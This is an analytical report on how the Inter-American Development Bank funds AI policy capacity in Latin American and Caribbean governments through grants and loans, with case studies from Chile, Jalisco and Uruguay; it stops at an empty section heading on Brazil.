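# Inter-American Development Bank Loans, Grants and Training for Government AI Policy

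## How the bank pays for AI work in governments

The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), founded in 1959 and based in Washington, lends money and gives advice to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. According to the IDB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 48 countries own it. Only 26 of them, called borrowing members, can take loans, and all 26 are in the region. The other 22 include the United States, Japan, Germany and China. Member governments elect or appoint the 14 executive directors on the Board, which approves projects and sets interest rates. Borrowing members have seats on the Board, so they help run the bank. Two sister institutions, IDB Invest and IDB Lab, work with private firms and start-ups, and the three together make up the IDB Group.

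Since 2019 the bank has also offered governments help with artificial intelligence. One kind of help is AI policy capacity-building, which helps a government set rules or a strategy for AI, or oversee its own use of it. The term does not cover general digitization, such as putting paper records online, or buying an AI system. A tax office that acquires software to flag suspicious returns may be no better at judging whether the software is fair.

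IDB projects can combine AI policy work with the use of AI itself. One IDB grant for AI in tax administrations covers both pilot projects and principles of transparency, ethics and non-discrimination, but only the work on principles clearly fits the definition of AI policy. The bank's statistics don't separate the two. Its indicator *Projetos que apoiam a transformação digital (%)* ("projects that support digital transformation") counts any new approval that uses digital technology to improve processes, skills, culture or business models, including a digital overhaul of Peru's Banco de la Nación.

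### Four ways of paying

| | Who repays? | Who spends? | What triggers payment? | Usual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical cooperation grant | Normally nobody | Often the IDB itself | Progress of the agreed work | About $0.1 million to $2 million |
| Investment loan | The borrowing government | Usually a government agency | Proof of eligible spending | Tens to hundreds of millions |
| Policy-based loan | The borrowing government | The government, through its general budget | Evidence of agreed reforms | Around $200 million |
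| Conditional credit line | The government, loan by loan | Depends on each operation under it | Nothing by itself | A ceiling over several operations |

A technical cooperation grant pays for advice, studies, training or pilots. The IDB also offers a repayable version, which its *Investment Lending* guide lists among the loans. The grants are small. The Early Warning System, an outside monitor of development-bank projects, lists $450,000 for a 2026 grant called *Identifying challenges for the advancement of AI in the public sector* and $100,000 for another, *Fostering AI adoption to Accelerate MSME Productivity in LAC*, which deals with small firms. A donor-funded grant on a subject other than AI was worth $2.1 million. The IDB named itself as that grant's executing agency, which hires the contractors and spends the money, and named governments and other public bodies as beneficiaries. A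 government can thus benefit from a grant without handling the money. Across all subjects, the bank approved $309 million in technical cooperation in 2025, according to the main text of its annual report, though a footnote gives $239 million.

An investment loan pays for listed goods, services and works, and the bank pays as the borrower submits proof of eligible expenditure. The loan's size depends on the project's estimated cost. An Argentine program of feasibility studies had $25 million, while the transport operations that the Board approved in 2025 averaged about $236 million. A government agency normally runs the work. In Paraguay, for example, the technology ministry has a unit for its IDB-financed digital program, according to La Nación's *Proyectos financiados por el BID deberán ajustarse a nuevas reglas de acceso* (2026). The IDB's *Financing Offerings* (2025) also describes a results-based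 version, in which the bank pays only after an independent party has verified the results.

With a policy-based loan, the country receives money for its general budget after it carries out reforms agreed with the bank and shows evidence of them. According to an IDB technical note, the funds are not tied to particular goods, works or budget items. The amount does not depend on the cost of the reforms. The IDB has traditionally based it on the country's financing needs, while a framework it approved in 2026 bases it on the expected impact of the reforms. The Evaluation Cooperation Group, a network of development banks' evaluation offices, counted around 19 such operations a year from 2013, worth almost $3.9 billion a year in total, or roughly $200 million each. It also cites IDB evaluators, who concluded that countries mostly used them as budget support in time of need.

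Loan totals can overstate spending on AI, because a government could adopt an AI decree as one condition of a $200 million loan and spend the whole sum on pensions. The $450,000 grant is far smaller, but all of it goes to work on AI.

The conditional credit line sets a ceiling on what a country can borrow through a series of separate loans, each with its own approval and contract. The loans count toward the ceiling, so adding the two together counts the same money twice. Until recently, the line covered only investment loans and guarantees. After a reform announced in early 2026, the IDB's *Conditional Credit Line for Integrated Projects* can combine investment loans, policy-based loans and technical cooperation over up to ten years. In principle, one credit line could now include the studies behind an AI law, a loan paid out once the law passes, and the systems the law applies to.

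### One loan from request to evaluation

A government that wants an investment loan to strengthen its digital agency, for example, raises the request during programming, the talks in which the bank and the country decide what to finance. Staff and officials then prepare a proposal. For a loan with a specific purpose, they must work out the cost, preliminary design and feasibility before approval. Grants also go through a version of programming. The paper for RG-T4762, the regional AI grant, has a line on whether the IDB had included it in the country strategy.

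Next, the Board votes on whether to authorize the bank to sign a contract with the government. For example, the IDB's *Resolution DE-158/25 and DE-159/25* (2025) authorizes the bank's president to sign a contract with Barbados for a water loan. The bank pays nothing until the contract is signed and the borrower has met any conditions for the first payment. The borrower must then hire contractors and document its spending.

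The bank can pay out a loan years after approving it. In 2025 the Board approved about $17.9 billion in operations, and the bank paid out nearly $11 billion, including money for loans approved in earlier years. At the end of the year about $36 billion in approved loans had not yet been paid out, more than three years' worth of payments at the 2025 pace. Net of repayments, the bank paid out $291 million in 2025.

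Governments sometimes delay drawing a loan on purpose. Uruguay put off drawing two policy-based loans until December 2008 and January 2009, when the collapse of Lehman Brothers had made market borrowing much more expensive. Under the IDB's *Programmatic Policy-Based Financing* terms, a borrower that has completed its reforms can now pay a fee to defer the money for up to three years and renew the deferral once for three more.

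Budget commitments, which come between approval and payment, normally cover money set aside for contracts and other obligations. La Nación put them at close to 93 percent for Paraguay's digital program. That figure doesn't measure how much the ministry has paid or what it has received in return.

While the project runs, the bank tracks it against a results matrix, a table of indicators, starting values and targets. The matrix should separate outputs, the things a project produces, such as a strategy or a course, from outcomes, the changes they bring about, such as ministries checking their algorithms for bias when they previously did not. In practice the two get mixed up. The IDB's *Results Matrix* (2026) for a regional grant on policy dialogue, with AI among its subjects, lists an "outcome" whose first indicator is the number of policy recommendations that business groups develop and pass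 to policymakers. That indicator measures an output, so the grant could hit its target without any government acting on a recommendation.

When a project ends, bank staff write a completion report with ratings. The Office of Evaluation and Oversight, which answers to the Board rather than to management, then checks every report, according to the IDB's *Independent Evaluation* guide. In the 2024 round, 63 percent of completed projects earned a positive overall rating, up 16 percentage points in a year but still below the 75 percent target. These ratings cover loans in every sector, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular. In describing this system, the bank mentions no equivalent check on every technical cooperation grant, though these grants tend to fund strategies and studies.

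### The AI Framework and fAIr LAC

In *Artificial Intelligence Framework for the Inter-American Development Bank Group* (January 2025), Vargas, Muente Kunigami and colleagues make the bank's case for spending on AI. They argue that the region needs both to "do more" with AI and to "do better" with it.

The paper finds that Latin America and the Caribbean is short of computing power, data and skilled people. The region ranks sixth of nine on the Global AI Index, with 41.5 points out of 100. The paper also says the region outpaces only Africa, which is hard to square with sixth place, and the index covers just six of the region's countries. People with AI skills make up 0.1 percent of the population by LinkedIn data, against 0.32 percent worldwide. To explain why a lag in use matters even if the technology arrives everywhere, the paper cites research by Comin and Mestieri on 25 technologies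 over two centuries. They found that poor countries now get new technologies sooner than they once did but use them less intensively, and that this difference in use accounts for nearly 75 percent of present gaps in income per person.

The second job is closer to building policy capacity. Most governments in the region have endorsed international AI principles, but few have turned them into usable rules. Seventeen of the bank's 26 borrowing members have data protection laws, and only five of those laws specifically address automated decisions. Some of the authorities that should enforce these laws do not exist yet, and others lack technical staff.

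From this the Framework derives three pillars:

- **Institutions and governance:** rules for AI, human oversight of automated decisions, and a body able to enforce the rules. That body might be a new agency as in Spain, existing agencies as in an Italian draft law, or the data protection authority as in France.
- **Data and infrastructure:** computing capacity, connectivity, and data that agencies can share safely.
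- **Human capital:** skills in the workforce and in government. The Framework's text calls this pillar "people"; the IDB's own abstract (2025) uses "human capital".

Building AI policy capacity falls mostly under the first pillar, and training officials falls under the third. The document leans toward speed, describing rapid and responsible adoption as urgent. Someone more worried about hasty adoption by weak agencies could take the same figures on missing regulators as a reason to wait. CaribMagPlus (2026) reported that a later IDB study describes regulation as the foundation of innovation and recommends rules proportionate to what each country's institutions can manage. The bank's list of operational policies now includes a *Digital Transformation and AI Thematic Framework Document 2026-2031*.

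The bank was working on AI ethics before the Framework. In April 2019 it launched fAIr LAC, a partnership of governments, companies, universities and civil society to promote the responsible use of AI. *The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America*, an early account on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a network of experts, an observatory to map AI projects in the region, and pilots in fields such as health, education and migration. The initiative adopted the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and used them to develop self-assessment tools and technical guidelines.

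Its successor, fAIr LAC+, gave government policy a more central role. The IDB (2023) presented it as a one-stop shop that would help policymakers write regulatory frameworks, train people in responsible use, and run sandboxes (controlled settings for testing a technology or rule before it applies widely). It also promised a network of research centres. These plans date from the launch and don't show what was done afterwards. The Framework later gave fAIr LAC+ the added task of coordinating AI work across the whole IDB Group.

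The bank pays for AI work in governments through grants and loans. fAIr LAC+ and the Framework, which make no loans and are not listed in the bank's catalogue of financing instruments, supply methods, experts and priorities. The regional grant RG-T4762, for instance, is structured around the three pillars.

### What the public can see

The IDB publishes much of its project paperwork. Its *Access to Information* register holds more than 286,000 documents, including monitoring and evaluation plans. The IDB also posts grant documents, procurement plans, terms of reference for consultants and the yearly audited accounts of projects. The timing of publication limits how useful these records are. The Board paper for *Scaling Results Based Interventions in LAC* (2024), a grant project, was marked "Public Upon Approval", so outsiders could read it only after the decision. Audited accounts show where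 the money went, but not whether officials learned to oversee AI.

The IDB's Board approved new disclosure rules on June 26, 2024, and they took effect on September 1, 2025, according to the bank's *Access to Information Policy Update*. Information is now public by default, and before withholding any of it, the bank must apply a harm test that weighs the damage from disclosure against the benefit. Paraguay's executing agencies attended a workshop on the changes in September 2026.

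The fullest outside analysis is *Comments and Final Recommendations* (2024) by the IDB Working Group, a coalition of civil-society groups. The coalition welcomes a cut in exceptions to disclosure from ten to six, a 25-calendar-day deadline for most replies, and the end of a power to withhold documents that would normally be public. People may also request documents anonymously, and the bank can black out part of a document instead of withholding all of it.

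The coalition worries most about borrowers' influence over what the bank releases. The IDB's *Access to Information Policy* (2010) let a country object to the release of information about itself, and *IDB-9*, a review by the bank's evaluation office, warned that this exception "could completely undermine" the reform. Under the new policy, clients own the information they give the bank, and the bank will consider their opinions on whether and when to release it. The IDB Working Group fears a "hidden exception" if those opinions decide the matter in practice. In an AI project, for example, a ministry might prefer to withhold its own assessment of a flawed system.

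## Grants for national AI strategies and ethics frameworks

The regional grant RG-T4762 offers all 26 of the IDB's borrowing members help with AI policy. The bank approved the $650,000 grant on July 21, 2025, according to the grant's public page, the Inter-American Development Bank's *Supporting the Advancement of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025). Governments contribute no money, and the bank has three years to spend the grant. The project document, the bank's *Apoyo al Avance de la IA en América Latina y el Caribe* (2025), divides the money among three components.

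| Component | Budget | Promised outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of knowledge | $300,000 | Two policy dialogues; a management course for 52 officials |
| Research and pilots | $200,000 | A platform with information on the bank's AI projects; three pilots |
| Governance | $150,000 | A report on policy models from abroad; a model AI policy; a method for measuring gaps in computing power; four national or sectoral strategies |

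The $150,000 governance budget must cover the four strategies, the report, the model policy and the method. An even split would leave about $21,000 for each of the seven products, and the strategies would get $37,500 each if they took the whole budget. A consultant could probably draft a strategy for $21,000, but that sum is unlikely to cover a long public consultation, let alone staff to carry the strategy out. The bank's target includes neither, since it calls for four strategies to be "generated" without requiring governments to adopt or fund them.

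The pilots, in fields such as justice, public security, health and employment, could cost at most about $67,000 each. Their budget must also cover the platform, which will have a chatbot for looking up lessons from the bank's AI projects. The bank wants the platform to inform its future grants and loans, so some of this money builds the bank's own capacity as well as governments'.

As of June 2026, the grant's page listed four planning documents from August 2025 but no progress report, finished strategy or pilot. Some of the outputs do seem to exist. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Costa Rica and the IDB Lead Regional Dialogue* describes a December 2025 meeting in San José that matches one of the two regional dialogues the bank promised. The bank has also published a model AI policy, Martorell and Porrúa's *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* (2026). Miguel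 Porrúa leads the grant's team, so the grant probably paid for the model policy.

Martorell and Porrúa want governments to put AI under someone with political influence, ideally in the presidency or a ministry with authority across government. That person would need a permanent technical unit and several years of funding. Committees with members from different ministries would make the working decisions, such as whether a pilot can go live, when a person must review the output, and when to shut a system down.

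They think that insisting on full explainability, transparency and non-discrimination from the start can block useful systems, especially in countries with weaker institutions, so these committees shouldn't always do it. This is the most debatable part of the model. They also write that public administrations often lack the specialist skills needed to check a system for bias, and an agency without those skills is badly placed to judge which safeguards can wait.

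Citing the 2025 edition of a Latin American AI index, they describe a region with many strategies but little action, where only a minority of countries have backed their strategies with money or detailed plans. This is a problem for RG-T4762 as well, because four more strategies would not fix it on their own.

### Paying to carry out a strategy

Costa Rica already has a national AI strategy, and it now has an IDB grant to help carry it out. The bank approved that grant, CR-T1308, on October 30, 2026, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Building an adequate ecosystem for AI development and deployment in Costa Rica* (2026). The Japan Special Fund provides $500,000. Another $50,000 is counterpart funding, the share of a project's cost that the government pays itself. The grant has four tasks:

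- assess the country's need for high-performance computing;
- set up an AI accelerator for the public sector;
- build AI skills among entrepreneurs;
- support the design and use of the OECD's AI toolkit.

The Japanese money alone is more than 13 times the most that RG-T4762 could spend on one strategy, but much of it may not go to AI policy. Only the OECD toolkit clearly helps the government set rules for AI or oversee it, while the other tasks concern computing power, adoption and private business. The grant is a few weeks old, too new to have results.

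The bank has also continued to fund general advice on strategies. In June 2026 it approved $600,000 for the *Adaptive AI Readiness Scorecard for Latin America and the Caribbean* (RG-T5053). The scorecard should help countries find what is holding back their AI sectors, such as market failures or poor coordination between institutions, and write better strategies. The bank began looking for contractors that month.

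In August, the Inter-American Development Bank approved RG-T4996, a $450,000 grant on public sector AI, according to the bank's project page. The grant pays for learning materials for officials, reference models for national AI strategies and data policies, and research into what stops public agencies from adopting AI.

RG-T4762 was already due to produce a model policy and a report on models from abroad. The three grants total $1.7 million and overlap enough that a ministry might reasonably ask which model to follow. Shared research can be cheaper than 26 separate studies, but each government still has to write, fund and enforce its own rules.

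The number of borrowing members with national AI strategies is poor evidence of what the IDB has achieved, because a strategy may have had other support. The Dominican Republic's 2023 *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial de la República Dominicana*, from the government's technology office (OGTIC), credits two other development banks. CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, helped with the method, and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration (CABEI) hired a consultant with expertise in AI policy. The government also organized working groups and an open public consultation.

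### Rules for tax offices and digital government

The Dominican Republic, El Salvador and Uruguay benefit from another IDB grant, RG-T4633, worth $150,000. The IDB's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence use in tax administrations* (2024) assigns $50,000 to designing a framework, $50,000 to a pilot in one tax office and $50,000 to training. The design money has to cover a study of how tax offices across the region use AI, then a framework customized for each of the three countries. That leaves less than $17,000 per country for work on data management, choice of models, privacy, and legal and ethical questions.

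The grant's main aim is to catch more tax evasion and fraud. Ethics is one part of a framework that serves that aim. An office under pressure to raise revenue may not be the best judge of how many false alarms are acceptable.

A Korean fund pays the full $500,000 for the Inter-American Development Bank's grant *Accelerating AI Adoption in Latin America and the Caribbean* (RG-T4439, 2024). The grant mainly treats AI as a tool for examining other rules, and $200,000 goes toward software that looks for gaps in a country's digital government rules.

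According to the Inter-American Development Bank's project document, the project first compiles standard laws and technical norms from around the world and breaks them down into sections and individual concepts. The software then compares a country's rules with this reference model and reports the main gaps. It can distinguish a country that has no law on electronic signatures, for example, from one whose law lacks a particular clause or definition. The texts in scope include AI strategies but also standards for exchanging data between agencies, so a good part of the work may have little to do with governing AI. The comparison would also not show whether a country enforces its rules.

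Another $200,000 of the Korean money is for at least two AI pilots, and the remaining $100,000 is for training and teaching materials. The bank approved the grant in June 2024 and published a request for firms in March 2025. The grant's page lists no results. In the project document, the bank acknowledges that national agencies may lack the technical capacity to put the proposed tools and policies into practice, and it plans to send specialists to help them define what they need.

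The bank has since approved more work on rules. The Early Warning System's *Regional initiative on AI and Better Regulation* (2026) records a $480,000 grant from August 2026 for Bolivia, Brazil and Honduras.

### fAIr LAC's tools

The bank's ethics work includes manuals. Hermosilla's *Responsible use of AI for public policy* guides officials who plan projects in which AI supports decisions, from initial design to monitoring. According to the manual, AI is useful only when it fits a defined policy problem and officials have dealt with the legal and ethical questions that automated decisions raise.

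The self-assessment tool fAIr LAC 3S is for start-ups and small firms rather than governments. In April 2026 the bank invited bids to update it, according to ConnectAmericas' *Update and technical improvement of the self-diagnosis tool "fAIr LAC 3S"* (2026). The tool could matter to a ministry that buys AI from such firms, but it doesn't train the ministry to check the firms' answers.

fAIr LAC has also had grant money for pilots in social services. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Design and Execution of Pilot Projects under fAIr LAC Initiative* (2023) gives $150,000 for RG-T3638. The page marks the grant as closed and lists no completion report. The Early Warning System's *Design and Execution of Pilot Projects Under fAIr LAC Initiative* has the same title and amount under another number, RG-T3840. These could be two records of one grant, so it would be unsafe to add them up to $300,000.

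### What governments did with the work

The best evidence of government use comes from Chile. In 2020 IDB Lab began funding a project on ethical algorithms at GobLab, the public innovation laboratory of Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. With IDB Lab's support, the university and the state purchasing agency ChileCompra wrote standard terms for buying AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. From December 2022, public agencies had to use these terms when they invited bids for AI and data science projects. Suppliers had to analyze risks and test their models for statistical fairness.

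*When Purchasing AI, Chile's Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples* (Kaye, 2024), a World Privacy Forum article, describes how one agency used the terms. SUSESO, which handles appeals over medical leave, applied them to two contracts in 2023, one for a model to help resolve medical leave claims and the other for an audit of a model it already used on workplace mental health claims.

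Rodrigo Moya, who managed both projects, told Kaye that the terms gave too much weight to price and too little to a supplier's experience with bias, security and transparency. They also gave no guidance on how staff and software should share a decision. Even so, he thought the terms made suppliers take ethics seriously, and he said they led him to spend time on it despite deadlines. This is one official's account, but it is independent of the bank and describes a change in how an agency worked.

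ChileCompra revoked the terms in December 2023 to adapt them to a new procurement law, and published optional guidance instead. In November 2024, Kaye still described the effort as on hold.

Other parts of the project have continued without IDB funding. Chile's national research agency has funded a second phase since July 2023, and the IDB no longer has a formal role, according to Indice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms*. Bodies including SUSESO and Chile's civil service agency have tried the resulting tools for measuring bias and documenting algorithms, according to the finance ministry (Ministerio de Hacienda).

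GobLab also worked with Chile's Transparency Council on a guide to algorithmic transparency. They surveyed more than 800 public bodies and tested a draft on seven algorithms in four of them. GobLab's director calls the guide a regulation, but Mediabanco describes it as a set of recommended good practices. IDB Lab has since begun working with Chilean municipalities, and in May 2026 it announced that 13 of them would join a coalition for responsible AI that aims to speed up adoption (IDB Lab, 2026).

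In the Mexican state of Jalisco, fAIr LAC supported a trial of AI screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The IDB case study *Implementación de inteligencia artificial para mejorar la atención de la retinopatía diabética* (Tejerina, Pérez Cuevas and García Castro, 2023) reports that three clinics screened 1,053 patients between August 2021 and March 2022. Commercial software called EyeArt graded photographs of their retinas, and ophthalmologists checked the results. The software missed 20 of the 306 patients who needed a referral and wrongly referred 190 of the 747 who did not.

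The case study's details are weaker than its headline results. According to its summary, about 29 percent of patients arrived without knowing they had a retinal condition. But only 54 patients, or 5 percent, had retinopathy serious enough to refer, and most of the rest of that 29 percent had photographs that the doctors could not grade. Of the 241 people referred to a hospital, 129 went. The study projects benefits of 9.5 times the cost if the state expands the program to seven clinics, but this assumes eight patients a day at each clinic, and the pilot averaged five to seven.

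The ethics oversight changed how the team handled patient data. On the advice of a risk and governance committee, the team tightened access to the patient database. The committee also pressed for recording patients' sex, which the doctors had not planned to do. The team rewrote the consent form too, because the original did not mention using the data in later studies.

Jalisco's government has since used the pilot's data. Moya-Sánchez, Sánchez-Perez and colleagues, most of them state officials, built their own screening software and tested it on photographs from the pilot (*Design and Validation of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence-based System*, 2025). It beat EyeArt on accuracy by 6 to 19 percent and performed about equally well across sex and age groups. The test shows that the government kept working on the problem after the pilot ended, but not that clinics now use the software,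 because the developers ran the test themselves on old photographs. It is harder to say how much credit the IDB deserves, since the pilot grew out of 2020 research involving some of the same people, and Jalisco therefore had capable staff before fAIr LAC arrived.

There is much less evidence from Colombia. Tejerina and colleagues name Bogotá as one of four fAIr LAC hubs, and a project document from the Inter-American Development Bank (2024) describes a planned grant for AI in the country's health system. Neither source shows a Colombian agency using a fAIr LAC tool.

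### Who should run the grant?

Local institutions ran the projects in Chile and Jalisco. fAIr LAC names Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez as the executing agency for the Chilean work, and its page on the retinopathy pilot names the Jalisco government and the university Tec de Monterrey. The IDB is the executing agency for RG-T4762, RG-T4439 and RG-T4633.

This arrangement weakens the claim that such grants build a government's own capacity. Under RG-T4762, the bank makes the final decisions on selecting, hiring, evaluating and paying consultants. Governments may comment, but their comments do not limit the bank's control. The bank also owns the products, though this probably matters less than it sounds, because the bank can transfer its rights by contract or release the work under an open license, as it did with the model AI policy.

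The hiring matters more because a government that wants to oversee AI needs people who can write a contract, compare bidders and reject poor work. SUSESO's staff practiced this by running their own tenders, but a ministry that receives a finished strategy from the bank's consultant may not get that practice.

The bank justifies its role by saying that RG-T4762 covers the whole region and that the bank has the most expertise in government AI projects. For the tax grant, it adds that the participating countries asked it to lead and that someone has to coordinate them. To involve governments closely, RG-T4762 provides for a permanent contact, or focal point, in each country's AI policy agency, and for governments to help plan the products as well as review them. A technical team of national delegates should keep the work going when ministers change.

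The bank's case is fairly strong for shared research, since 26 governments can't easily hire one consultant together. It is weaker for a national strategy, where a single government is the client and bears the consequences. The tax grant's project document warns that the tools and studies "may not fully resonate with the countries involved." It proposes to address this through high-level contact with the tax offices and technical collaboration on the final products.

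Chile and Jalisco both had strong teams to begin with, so their experience doesn't prove that local control is better in general. A ministry with no AI staff might struggle to run even a small contract, and its only alternative to a strategy from the bank's consultant could be no strategy.

RG-T4762 allocates its pilots in an odd way if the aim is to help such ministries. The bank will issue a call and accept requests in the order they arrive until the money runs out, and it requires a letter of no objection from the country concerned. This process is simple and hard to manipulate, but it favors agencies that already have staff ready to write an application. RG-T4439 gives priority to countries outside the top 50 in a United Nations ranking of digital government, though they must also show that they can carry out and monitor the project.

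## Digital government loans and the share that reaches AI

The IDB's digital government loans are many times larger than its AI grants, but most of the money pays for online services, records, networks and security. AI receives only a small part of Uruguay's latest loan, 5895/OC-UR. The bank approved the $20 million loan on June 26, 2024, according to the IDB's *Digital Transformation for a Smart Nation I*. The government adds $4.4 million in counterpart funding. AGESIC, the digital government agency, runs the program and reports to the president's office. The loan is the first of three planned under a $74 million conditional credit line.

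### Uruguay's 2024 loan

In the loan proposal, Pareja Glass, Vásquez Rossi and colleagues, in *Digital Transformation for a Smart Nation I*, divide the $24.4 million like this:

| Part of the program | Budget | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Digital government, excluding experimentation | $13.275 million | 54.4% |
| Development and experimentation | $0.625 million | 2.6% |
| Cybersecurity | $6.0 million | 24.6% |
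| Digital health | $4.0 million | 16.4% |
| Administration, evaluation and audit | $0.5 million | 2.0% |

The budget line closest to AI is experimentation, which should produce six projects based on "emerging technologies" over three years, at about $104,000 each. The budget doesn't require the technology to be AI, so AGESIC could meet the target with six blockchain projects.

AI's share could also be higher than 2.6 percent. The health budget has $380,000 for new technologies, including telehealth, and $540,000 for making more use of the data in patients' electronic records. If all of those two lines and the experimentation line went to AI, the share would be 6.3 percent. The program also includes nine projects to improve data and administrative records, which have no separate budget figure. Good records help AI systems, but governments need them even without AI. The amounts within each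 part are indicative, so the final split may differ.

None of the seven outcome indicators in the results matrix concerns AI. One is the share of government transactions that people complete fully online, which should rise from 58 to 83 percent. Another is the average number of basic security measures that an agency has adopted, which should rise from 1.75 to 2.20 out of eight. The economic case for the loan rests on fewer trips to government offices and better monitoring of patients at risk of a stroke, not on AI.

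The loan also pays $2.8 million, more than four times the experimentation budget, to keep 24 consultants whom AGESIC hired under three earlier IDB loans. They work in AGESIC's technical units, so the money maintains expertise inside the government. But some of that expertise depends on successive loans, although AGESIC plans to pay for the people it still needs when the program ends, as it has done before.

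Two small grants add to the bank's work in Uruguay. In November 2024 the bank approved $125,000 to help AGESIC carry out the loan and manage its technology, according to the IDB's *Operational support for the Digital Transformation for a Smart Nation*. The grant's stated purpose doesn't include AI. In August 2026 the bank approved a further $250,000, which the Early Warning System's *Strengthening the strategic management of government priorities through digital public innovation* lists as a loan but describes as technical cooperation. One of its three objectives includes adopting AI solutions. The other two concern tracking government priorities and strengthening the bodies that oversee public integrity and money laundering.

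### The 2019 loan and Uruguay's AI strategy

AGESIC did clearer work on AI policy under an earlier loan, 4867/OC-UR, which the bank approved in September 2019. The bank lends $25 million of the program's $30 million cost, according to the IDB's *Program to Support the Digital Government Strategy*, and Uruguay pays the rest. The 2024 proposal gives the full $30 million as the size of the loan. The program's main aim is to make it cheaper for people and businesses to deal with the government.

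The original list of products did not mention AI. According to the midterm evaluation *Programa de Apoyo a la Estrategia de Gobierno Digital* (Rocha, 2024), AGESIC replaced one product, a model for managing data across government, with two others around the start of 2023: designing strategies for data and AI, and putting them into practice.

Uruguay already had an AI strategy by then. It covered the government's own use of AI and was part of the digital plans up to 2020, according to Digital Watch's *Uruguay's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy for Digital Government*. It called for training across central government, technical guides for choosing and building AI systems, and standards for auditing algorithms.

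The loan supported AI policy capacity-building. With it, AGESIC set out to update this strategy and extend it to the whole country, including private companies. It brought legislators, officials, the courts, state companies and non-governmental organizations into working groups, which discussed themes such as ethics and security and then proposed actions for each. AGESIC wrote drafts from their work and planned a public consultation for March or April 2024, with a final document in June. It also planned an observatory to show the public how the state uses AI.

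AGESIC was due to finish two data and AI strategies by the end of 2023 but had finished none. Rocha nevertheless says the strategy work had great impact, and the evaluation's conclusions do not list it among the missed targets. All five listed interviewees worked at AGESIC, which may explain some of the optimism.

The spending figures are more useful:

| Work on data and AI | Spent by the end of 2023 | Share of all program spending |
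|---|---|---|
| Designing the strategies | $159,000 | 1.2% |
| Putting strategies into practice | $959,000 | 7.1% |
| The data model that AGESIC dropped | $530,000 | 3.9% |

The two AI products took about 8 percent of the $13.6 million the program had spent. That is a larger share than the 2024 loan sets aside for experimentation, even though the 2019 loan was not designed around AI. But the figures combine AI with data management. Oddly, they also show that AGESIC spent six times as much on carrying out strategies as on writing them, when it had not finished any.

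Rocha partly explains this by noting that AGESIC continued to carry out actions from the old strategy while it prepared the new one. According to the evaluation, this work also produced web services that stop agencies from asking people for the same information twice, and a single login for government systems. These are worthwhile, but a single login is ordinary digital government. Only the $159,000 clearly went to writing policy, though that is still more than four times what the regional grant RG-T4762 could spend on any one of its four strategies.

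UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, also had a part in the strategies. Pareja Glass and colleagues write that AGESIC would coordinate with it, under an agreement, to support updating both strategies. They give no funding or staff figures, and Rocha doesn't mention UNESCO when describing the working groups, so it is hard to say how much it contributed.

In the same proposal, the bank concedes that the 2019 program worked on online transactions "without achieving the expected levels of adoption." People completed 1.61 million transactions wholly or partly online in 2023, against a target of 2.1 million. The 2024 loan therefore concentrates on getting agencies and the public to use what AGESIC has already built. An AI strategy could easily run into the same problem, since agencies can ignore guidelines too.

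The evaluation's financial score is less informative. AGESIC spent 100 percent of the planned amount, but only under an adjusted plan whose figures match the actual spending on every product. The original plan was to spend $14.9 million by the end of 2023, $1.3 million more than AGESIC actually spent.

### What other loans buy

Uruguay's fiscal management loan and three loans in Brazil and Argentina differ in what they plan to do with AI, if they plan anything.

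| Loan | IDB's share | AI work in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal management, Uruguay | $20 million | AI to process large amounts of data at the tax authority |
| PRODIGITAL, Brazil | $150 million | AI tools, as an option for states and cities |
| Piauí Mais Digital, Brazil | $50 million | An AI certificate for public employees; support for the state's AI secretariat |
| National State Transformation I, Argentina | $300 million | None in the bank's announcement |

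The IDB presents Uruguay's fiscal loan as a way to improve spending, procurement and tax collection. The loan clearly funds the use of AI rather than rules or oversight.

Under PRODIGITAL, the IDB lends $150 million to BNDES, Brazil's national development bank, which adds $30 million and lends the money to states and to cities of more than 100,000 people. Each borrower assesses its own weaknesses on an online platform, then picks products from a menu. In *PRODIGITAL*, Lafuente, Pierri and colleagues list AI tools among the innovative products, alongside digital payments, data exchange and cybersecurity.

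No product on the menu is compulsory. The bank expects each borrower to digitize some services and internal processes, but it has no such expectation for AI. The Board approved the loan on January 24, 2025, according to the IDB's *PRODIGITAL* page. Because AI was optional, nobody could have calculated its share at that point. The bank expected about ten cities to borrow an average of $12 million each and two states to borrow $30 million each. If none chose AI tools, the program could still meet all its main targets, which concern the amount of lending, the quality and use of digital services, and savings for the public. The IDB did not mention AI when it announced the loan.

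The Piauí loan comes closest to AI policy. Part of it will strengthen the northeastern Brazilian state's secretariat for AI, the digital economy, science, technology and innovation, which the IDB calls the first in the country with a mandate for AI. That could mean hiring people who can write rules and check how other departments use AI, a kind of support that most digital loans lack. It could also mean hiring more staff to promote the digital economy, since the bank places this support in the part of the program that deals with businesses.

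The certificate is meant to help public employees make the best use of digitized and automated services rather than supervise AI. The bank put AI in the headline of its announcement but gave no budget for either activity. The loan's formal objectives concern connectivity, digital services, public management and the digital skills of companies. In the Governo do Estado do Piauí's *Mensagem nº 73, de 22 de abril de 2025* (2025), the governor asked the state assembly to authorize the loan and mentioned AI once, as part of an effort to reduce domestic violence and include vulnerable groups.

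Piauí has another IDB loan, of $53 million, to modernize its finances. As with Uruguay's fiscal loan, the IDB includes wider use of data analytics and AI among the loan's aims.

Argentina's loan is the largest of the group, but the IDB mentioned no AI work when it announced it. The loan funds public employment reforms, including voluntary departures, as well as shared digital infrastructure and procurement systems. It is the first loan under a credit line of up to $800 million. If all digital government lending were counted as support for AI, Argentina's loan would count for fifteen times as much as Uruguay's 2024 loan.

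### From approval to spending in Brazil

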